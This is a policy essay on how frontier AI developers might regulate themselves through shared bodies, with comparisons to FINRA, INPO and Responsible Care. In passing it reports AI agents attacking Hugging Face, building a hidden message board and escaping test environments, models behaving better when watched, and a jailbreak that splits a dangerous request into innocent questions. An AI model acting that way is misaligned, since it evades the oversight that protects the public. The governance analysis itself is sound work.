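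The most serious limit is the lack of accident data, although even NASA had very little. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* noted that the shuttle had suffered two fatal accidents in 113 flights. The shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing anyone, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the risk on each flight had stayed at 2 in 113, there would still have been about a two in three chance of 22 safe flights in a row. NASA would have needed around 170 before luck became an unlikely explanation. A developer that trains a few frontier models a year will never build up such a record for any one kind of model, and it would be unacceptable to let AI catastrophes happen in order to measure their rate.

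Developers have a large advantage in that they can easily repeat a software failure. OpenAI could replay the Hugging Face incident to test its new monitoring, while NASA could not launch Columbia again. A developer can also run the same test thousands of times and keep records of every near miss. This makes up for some of the missing accident data, but not all of it, because a capable model, unlike physical hardware, can behave better when it detects that it is being watched.

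A board that wants to know whether its safety function is working therefore can't wait for the accident rate to fall. It could start by asking how often the company has waived its own safety requirements, who approved each waiver, and how many of those waivers anyone has reviewed since.

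## Proposals for one body across AI developers

A board can find out how many safety requirements its own company has waived, but not how many its rivals have. A body that held every frontier developer to the same rules could check all of them. The developers already share an organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has almost no power over them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Members compare methods for testing models and managing risks. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had also agreed to share sensitive information about flaws in safeguards, threats to their models and worrying capabilities.

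A tester at one company might find that splitting a request into six innocent-looking questions gets the company's model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The same trick may well work on other companies' models, so a quick warning could protect all of them. But the Forum can't make companies act on the warning, and one might fix the flaw that afternoon while another waits until after its next launch.

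Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The companies that signed the White House accord still plan to coordinate through it, although one of them, xAI, was not a member in July.

### Hassabis's proposal for a testing body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a stronger proposal on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. He was reacting partly to the US government's use of an export-control order in June to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global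 AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* outlines a plan for a standards body under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class", whether it came from America or China and whether or not its weights were public. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

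At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

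Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the developers had a say, they could keep finding reasons to wait. In his essay, he says only that the board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He promised in an interview with Axios that independent members would hold a majority.

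Thirty days is also rather short. The missing safeguards in the earlier hospital example would have taken five weeks to build, so if the body discovered that model's hacking ability on the tenth day of its review, the developer couldn't finish them by the planned launch date. During the voluntary stage, it could launch without them. A test before release also wouldn't cover models that developers never mean to release, like the OpenAI model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. Hassabis would encourage developers to have strong internal security and enough safety researchers, but he doesn't propose that the body inspect how they use models internally.

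The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral also notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Compulsory tests would give the body some influence over companies that want American customers, but much less over a developer that publishes its model weights.

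### From a White House draft to a Standards Authority

The government seemed interested at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal three days after Hassabis published his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal under review. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a report based on unnamed sources.

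By mid-September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body of their own. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised Trump against the idea. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. Sam Altman said the same day that it would be good for AI companies to work together so that they didn't have to rush safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

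Most of the details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan adds that they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering well-known people for chief executive. According to later reports, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. None of these reports explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

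OpenAI has confirmed the joint work and its origin in Hassabis's plan, but the lack of government oversight, the name and the timetable come from anonymous sources, and the companies could still change them. No company appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026. The decision that month to coordinate the White House accord through the Frontier Model Forum suggests that the new authority wasn't ready to take on that role.

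Hassabis had presented voluntary testing as the first step towards a legal requirement, which the government was supposed to impose. If the anonymous accounts are right, the plan lost that requirement, its most important feature, between July and September. The authority would then need another way to bind Meta, whose chief executive reportedly opposed the idea, and any other developer that saw an advantage in staying out.

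### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, which buy and sell investments for their customers. The industry funds FINRA, which makes rules for its member firms and enforces them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and serves as the government backstop because it can approve, overrule or replace FINRA's decisions.

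A new brokerage firm that wants to sell bonds to pensioners has to join FINRA before it can trade, and it can't choose a more lenient regulator instead. Its fees and those of more than 3,000 other firms support FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

To make a substantial change, such as requiring firms to review more of their salespeople's calls, FINRA publishes a proposal, the public comments, and the SEC decides whether to approve it. Thomas says this often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

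A year later, FINRA's examiners visit the firm and discover that nobody has been reviewing the calls. They investigate and find that one salesman has been pushing unsuitable bonds. FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers and suspend the salesman or bar him from the business permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If FINRA ignored the problem, the SEC could take action itself.

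The table compares this arrangement with Hassabis's proposal and the authority that the three companies are reportedly planning.

| Part of FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Firms must join | Voluntary at first; later, models must pass tests before US deployment | No legal requirement reported |
| The SEC approves rules | Federal oversight, but no agency named to approve rules | Reportedly no government oversight |
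| Examiners inspect firms | The body tests models before release | Standards for testing and certified auditors; unclear who would inspect companies |
| Fines, suspensions and bans | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | None described |
| Appeals to the SEC and the courts | None described | None described |

Compulsory membership makes the rest of FINRA's powers effective. A brokerage firm accepts a large fine because it can't trade if FINRA expels it. An AI developer expelled from the planned authority could keep selling its models and would lose only whatever prestige membership brought. Big customers or insurers might insist on membership, which would make expulsion a stronger penalty, but the companies can't count on that.

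The authority would also have very few members. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little loss of income. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic funded the authority equally, it would lose a third of its income if any one of them left. That risk could make its chief executive reluctant to hold back a Google model, even if Google never threatened to leave.

Thomas proposes a version much closer to FINRA. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as computing power or revenue, to join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum would become the self-regulatory organisation and could suspend a model, fine its developer or, in an extreme case, ban the company from operating. The agency would have the final say over rules and punishments.

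In Thomas's scheme, each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. He expects perhaps a dozen member companies, so giving independent directors a majority, as FINRA does, would require at least 13 of them and a board of at least 25. A board that large would be too unwieldy to decide quickly whether to stop a launch. Letting the companies jointly elect a few directors would probably work better.

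### Verifiers, laboratories and incident reports

A shared body could write rules without enforcing them, or enforce rules that others write. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government would decide what results it wanted, such as a very low chance of a serious accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete, so one that invented a faster and better test could win customers.

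Competition might also encourage regulators to be lenient. A developer whose model broke into the hospital network on 6 of 20 attempts could ask three private regulators how they interpret "reliably" and hire the one with the most convenient answer. The government could withdraw that regulator's licence, but only if it noticed the problem. Thomas raises a related objection to a version in which a group of government-appointed experts licenses auditors. He argues that the experts would have to run their own tests to check the auditors' results, so he thinks one organisation might as well do both jobs.

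This seems hasty. Checking a sample of an auditor's work takes less work than doing all of it, and a second tester might catch what the first missed. But Thomas is right that the government would still need its own experts. fathomai's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* gives another reason for the government to stay involved. Private regulators may have the technical knowledge, but deciding which risks society should accept is partly a question of values, and voters haven't given these companies the right to answer it.

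Developers could instead share only a testing laboratory. They would bring their models to one secure site, where the same staff would run the same tests on each. Customers and governments could then compare the results, which is hard when one company gives its model an hour to attack a network and another gives it a day. Sharing a laboratory would also spread the cost of computing. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns that only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. But if the laboratory only reports results, each developer would still decide whether to release its model.

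A shared incident-reporting centre would need even less access. Developers would send it accounts of accidents and near misses, and it would look for patterns and warn other developers. For example, if OpenAI had reported the agents' improvised message board in June, another developer could have checked whether its own agents had built one. The White House's AI task force has begun working on ways for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

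The hard part of running such a centre is getting companies to be frank. An engineer will write a fuller account of a near miss if prosecutors can't use it against her employer. Yet a company shouldn't be able to escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it first. After OpenAI's agents infiltrated one of its health websites, the Australian government accepted a recommendation to explore protections for people who report incidents and near misses. But Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of a new AI regulator doesn't cover limits on how officials may use the reports.

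In the most ambitious design, rival developers would combine part of their safety functions in one jointly run organisation. Its staff could evaluate every member's models during training and move between companies as needed. No head of research would control an evaluator's promotion, and a small developer could use the same biologists as Google. But the organisation would hold almost every member's secrets, and if its staff shared a mistaken idea about how to test for deception, all the members would make the same mistake. Companies would also have to trust staff who had recently worked inside a competitor.

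The next table compares these designs. The last three rows describe the simplest form of each idea, which a law could strengthen.

| Design | Membership | Funding | Access to models | Sanctions | Government backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-regulator, as Thomas proposes | Compulsory above a threshold | Fees from developers | As much as its rules require | Fines, suspension of a model, bans | Agency can overrule rules and punishments |
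| Licensed private regulators | Developers must choose one | Developers pay the one they choose | Enough to judge whether the developer meets the government's goals | Depends on powers granted by law | Government sets goals and can withdraw licences |
| Shared testing laboratory | Voluntary | Developers, government or both | Direct access, usually before release | None | None |
| Shared incident-reporting centre | Voluntary | Developers, government or both | Reports and records, seldom the model itself | None | None |
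| Jointly run safety organisation | Voluntary | Members | Broad, including during training | Whatever members agree by contract | None |

An incident-reporting centre looks like the best place to start, because it can be useful even if only some developers join and none gives up control over its releases. One of the panellists Broadband Breakfast covered also expected transparency and incident reporting to win agreement soonest. But a company could report every near miss and still launch too early, which is the problem that makes common rules attractive. Preventing early launches requires some power over members, which only the first two designs have.

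### Money, access and secrets

Nguyen and colleagues think that choosing FINRA as a model leaves most questions open, and they worry most about independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the crisis badly damaged trust in the ratings. FINRA tries to avoid this kind of conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones, but a public governor may hope for an industry job later.

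They would therefore split the work and its funding. Neutral funders, with no contribution from AI companies, would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Organisations committed to the public interest, such as the research institute RAND, would do the testing. In the hospital example, a neutrally funded group would define "reliably", the developers would pay for the replica network, and RAND might run the attack. A developer that stopped paying could lower the quality of the test without being able to change what counted as passing.

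This is a better safeguard than an independent majority on the board, but it is harder to finance. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who the neutral funders would be. If the government doesn't pay, foundations might, but they can lose interest after a few years, and the body would then be tempted to ask the companies for money.

Evaluators usually get access to a model only when its developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit funding and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after an embarrassing result. The access would include internal models that customers never see, which would close one of the larger gaps in Hassabis's plan.

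More access increases the risk of espionage, because a body that could examine every leading developer's unreleased models would become one of the most valuable targets for spies in the world. Some of its findings would be dangerous to reveal, such as exactly how a model broke into a power station's network. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a general rating, giving the developer confidential findings and classifying the most dangerous details. They want these categories in place before the first such finding, because officials improvising under pressure will tend to classify too much.

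They also doubt current tests are reliable enough to certify a model as safe. A certificate describes only the version tested, and the developer may change the model the following week. They would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and admit that early judgements are provisional. This makes sense, and it means the shared body would spend much of its time examining how each company's own safety function works.

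### Whether industry rules are enough

Several critics think a body without government power would be inadequate however well the companies designed it. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes faith in exclusive self-regulation as "somewhere between naïveté and hubris". It calls for Congress to act first and for standards from both industry and civil society. An earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, argues that without enforceable and uniform standards, some companies will cut corners and leave everyone else to bear the consequences. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

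In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, provided that they don't replace public oversight. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, is more suspicious. In *Slippery slop*, she argues that Meta's experiments in self-governance, which began around 2018, seemed intended more to keep the government away than to restrain the company. A voluntary AI authority that tests a few models impressively could likewise persuade Congress that it needn't act.

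The usual reply is that a law may never pass. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* argues that Republican opposition and industry lobbying will block strict federal rules like those California first considered in SB 1047, while a self-regulatory model might win support from both parties. Thomas thinks this model could satisfy both people worried about safety, who would get binding rules, and the industry, which would help write them. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives have circulated a bill that would replace state laws on frontier safety, but it is still a draft.

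This reply supports a weak body better than a strong one. FINRA can punish its members because Congress and the SEC gave it that power, so a true AI equivalent would also need a law. Even the milder version, under a White House order, reportedly stalled. The companies can quickly set up only a body without legal power, and the case for it has to be that imperfect common standards are better than none while Congress decides.

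Khan answers that the government can already use existing laws, including those on defective products and negligence. These laws matter, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that officials are willing to rely on existing law. But most such cases begin after somebody has been harmed. As Thomas points out, a company may also give less weight to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

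Any public alternative would also need more skilled testers. The US Department of Commerce has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director left in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and gave it a more industry-friendly mission. It cannot force a developer to hand over a model. Two private groups, METR and Redwood Research, produced the best-known independent account of the attack on Hugging Face.

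The centre still has some influence. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July only after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. But that influence depended on the fear of another export-control order, and a future administration might not be willing to issue one. Thomas wants the new supervising agency to use the centre's expertise without taking it away from its current work. That may be hard because the government has so few qualified people.

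### What a shared body needs from each company

A shared body can't replace the safety function inside each developer, because it would hear about most problems too late. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide within hours whether to stop a test. An authority in another city, with three companies to watch and no access to the test's records, could hardly have decided faster. It could have required OpenAI to pause whenever agents reached the internet, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise the event and order the pause.

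FINRA similarly requires each brokerage firm to appoint a chief compliance officer, and the firm's chief executive must certify every year that it has processes for following the rules. Examiners then have somebody to question and a signed statement to compare with what they find. An AI authority could ask for an officer and a yearly certification without any breakthrough in testing. Neither Hassabis's essay nor the reports about the planned authority mention such an officer, which is a strange omission in a scheme modelled on FINRA.

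The shared body could help that officer in return. If it defined "reliably" for all developers, the head of product couldn't argue that a rival used a looser reading. If it required developers to report every waiver, the officer would know that someone outside the company would read about it when the chief executive overruled her. She might also be able to call an expert at the authority who had seen the same strange test result at another developer.

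Companies may use the authority as an excuse to do less testing themselves. A chief financial officer could reasonably ask why the company needs forty evaluators when the authority tests every model before release. If the company cut the team to ten, it might not examine the model during its months of internal use, and the authority would have less evidence to review. The authority could prevent this by refusing to test a model until the developer had submitted its own full assessment, and by checking that the people who wrote it had enough time, computing power and independence.

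## Evidence from self-regulation in other industries

An industry authority for frontier AI would be new, but American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have policed themselves for decades. The nuclear utilities have the best record, and they began regulating themselves after an accident that frightened all of them.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, many utility executives had thought a nuclear plant was much like a coal plant, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. They watched how much electricity it produced and left the harder work of running it to others. After the accident they realised that a mistake at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Within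 the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

INPO relies mainly on peer review. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant. A visiting shift supervisor might notice that the operators silence a recurring alarm without looking for its cause, and might recognise the habit because her own plant once had it.

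INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade and a written report, and keeps both from the public. The chief executives of the other utilities learn the grade at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose business he endangers. The grade also affects the plant's insurance premium and coverage, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. If the plant still doesn't improve, INPO takes the matter to the utility's board, and its pressure can lead the utility to replace executives or shut down a reactor. Some members resisted in the first five years, but senior executives reviewed the arrangement and gave INPO more authority.

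Even so, INPO could be slow to get results. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect, but peer pressure worked much better after the closure. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

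Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews and judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. His title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another. He also called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox quote the phrase in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

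The plants improved. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. According to INPO, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by 2010 it usually went a whole year without doing so. An INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility could hope to earn back what it spent on following INPO's advice.

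It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after 1979, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to those rules and to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. From the late 1990s, utilities also sold almost half of American reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance. INPO oversaw those reactors both before and after the sales, so membership can't explain that part of the gain.

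INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit for the earlier gains, since its visits covered working habits that federal rules hardly addressed. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has a reason to praise them, because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend cutting federal inspections.

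The system has missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Both INPO and the NRC had overseen the plant for years. POGO (1999), a watchdog group, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, although the NRC had listed some of the underlying problems as resolved as early as 1978.

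INPO is also struggling to recruit new reactor companies. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for much larger reactors. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the big utilities control it and have little interest in welcoming competitors. He also says that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. A start-up with no operating reactor has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility does, and may see INPO mainly as an expense.

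After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the presidential commission on the spill recommended that the oil industry create a safety body similar to INPO. The commission's co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that this body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The industry instead put its new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, although the commission had wanted the two kept apart. AI developers face a similar choice about whether to give safety rules to an organisation that also lobbies for them in Washington.

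### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most did not distinguish between companies. Jean Bélanger, head of the Canadian industry's association, warned that if a paint company made a mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush", according to *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb.

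The main American chemical industry trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme included more than 100 management practices but did not set performance levels. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that it might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. When King and Lenox wrote, around 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

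The study compared programme members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. Federal law required the plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers did not have to rely on the programme's own figures.

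King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They judged toxicity by the smallest spill that companies had to report to the government, which was one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its kind, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by plant size.

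Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors, from 1990 to 1996. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the study's ten years, but the acceleration after 1990 came mostly from non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

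King and Lenox's study is better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed that improvement. When they compared each company with its own past, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study covers routine pollution, not accidents like the one at Bhopal.

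King and Lenox explain the result partly by adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to shield themselves from criticism. After a spill, a careless company could cite its membership as evidence that it took safety seriously. Members could also adopt the programme on paper and do little else, since nobody checked. Michael Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that joining cost little and that the rules were not enforced.

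Free riding is a separate problem, in which a company benefits from others' efforts without contributing. Nash notes that companies can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining it. Similarly, a chemical company that spent nothing on safety still gained if its rivals' spending improved the industry's reputation.

A voluntary AI authority could easily suffer from both. A developer with weak controls might join to have a certificate to show after an accident. Another might stay out, save the cost of testing, and still benefit if the authority's work persuaded Congress that no law was needed. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them without reducing the harm they do. An AI authority that spent most of its budget on announcements would invite the same criticism.

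### Stockbrokers and their regulators

FINRA, the brokerage regulator on which Demis Hassabis modelled his plan, has real powers over its members but a mixed history. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), dates from 1939. At first the SEC mostly stayed in the background. According to the Cato Institute, experience exposed gaps in the industry's self-policing, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private regulators' rules and punishments, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

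The NASD still had trouble acting against its most powerful members. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many of the biggest stocks on Nasdaq, which the NASD ran, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price, which is a cost to investors, at 25 cents or more per share when it could have been 12.5 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD and that it had failed to police them. The NASD then separated its regulatory work from running the market.

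Between 2003 and 2005, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, now called FINRA, received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford's firm, which sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua. Its staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell within their authority. The fraud, worth about $7 billion, came to light in 2009, and FINRA's own review that year found that it had missed several chances to investigate. An AI authority with power over released models could similarly hesitate to investigate a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

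Government oversight doesn't guarantee success either. Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts at the NASD, ran his fraud through an investment advice business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority but failed to catch him despite years of detailed warnings.

The SEC supervised the parent companies of the five largest investment banks under a voluntary programme that they could leave. In September 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme and said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". This was a government programme rather than self-regulation, but an AI authority that members could leave at will would have the same weakness.

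Steele draws on the history of finance to argue that rules for AI should not lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Nasdaq case supports his argument, because large dealers profited from weak enforcement while investors paid for it. The argument also applies to how an industry body is governed, and having few developers on its board would reduce the danger.

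Defenders of the FINRA model stress speed and expertise. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) accepts that a FINRA-style body seems odd for the Trump administration, but argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. This is a fair point about writing rules, but FINRA inspects some firms infrequently. It is moving certain firms from an examination every four years to one every six, according to *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* (FinTech Global). A frontier developer would train several generations of models between visits on either schedule, so an AI authority would need something closer to permanent inspectors.

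### The conditions, checked against frontier AI

Comparing these industries suggests four conditions that help self-regulation work. The table gives a rough judgement of each, and covers the chemical industry as it was when King and Lenox studied it.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Brokerage | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Mainly through reputation | Sometimes | Partly |
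| Expulsion would hurt | Yes, through insurance and closer federal attention | Little | Yes, the firm could hardly trade | Little |
| A regulator stands behind the body | Yes | Not behind the programme itself | Yes | In part, and unevenly |
| Others can measure the results | Fairly well | Yes, for toxic emissions | Partly, since fraud is hidden | Poorly |

AI developers are somewhat exposed to one another's accidents. The FTC is investigating several developers, and a catastrophe would presumably bring strict laws for all. But after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could buy a similar model from Anthropic or Google. A developer may therefore gain from a rival's moderate accident, even though it would lose from a disaster. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David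 Victor, who sits on an INPO advisory board, doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to produce a proper system of self-regulation.

A law could increase the exposure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Reddy argues that this gives each operator a strong reason to watch the others. Congress could require frontier developers to share the cost of an AI catastrophe in the same way. The rule would need careful design, because a reckless company would have less reason to prevent damage if it paid only part of the cost.

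Insurance could also make expulsion from the authority more damaging, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that was no longer a member, or charge it much more. But insurers are currently retreating from AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and they can't offer a discount for a good grade on cover they don't sell. Car insurance suggests a solution. Most American drivers must have it, so insurers pay for many crashes and have good reason to fund independent crash tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* considers this a better model for AI than ordinary product testing. In ordinary product testing, the buyers who want safe goods are usually the people the goods might hurt, but much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it.

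The largest gap in the United States may be the lack of a regulator to back up self-regulation. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to step in. The June order that froze Anthropic's models makes that seem a little too strong. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of intervention less transparent, accountable and stable than action under a statute. The NRC, by contrast, can close a reactor under a licence whose terms the operator knew in advance. The European Commission has clearer powers over AI, so an industry body might get regulatory backing from Brussels sooner than from Washington.

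Brundage (2026), formerly of OpenAI, and his co-authors write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. An authority could still measure some useful things, such as how often agents escape from their test environments, how long staff take to stop them and how many safety requirements each company has waived.

However, a developer that monitored its models closely would record more escapes, and might look worse than one that barely monitored them. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies that reported carefully. A peer reviewer could address this by staging an escape and timing how long the developer takes to notice. Victor expects few developers to lend their best engineers for this work or to give rivals access to their secrets. He suggests that the authority hire its own engineers from the many who are worried about AI,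 and pay them well enough to stay.

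## How rivalry between developers affects safety functions

A developer that lends its engineers to inspect a rival is helping a company that competes for its customers. Rivalry also affects safety work within each company. A safety officer may have a clear mandate, a veto and direct access to the board, but the head of product will also tell the directors that a competitor is about to launch first.

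### Deadlines, people and computing power

Developers usually consider more than their own model when they choose a launch date. In February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors hurried out their own models, and it was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. That would have been a very bad time for a tester to ask for two more weeks. In such a week, testers know the launch date and will tend to plan tests that fit it, even if nobody orders them to rush.

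People who can find flaws in a frontier model can often improve one too, so safety work and the next model compete for the same staff. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has recently moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. A rival that makes no such transfer can keep its own technical staff working on its next model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models, which a company that doesn't monitor can use for customers or training instead.

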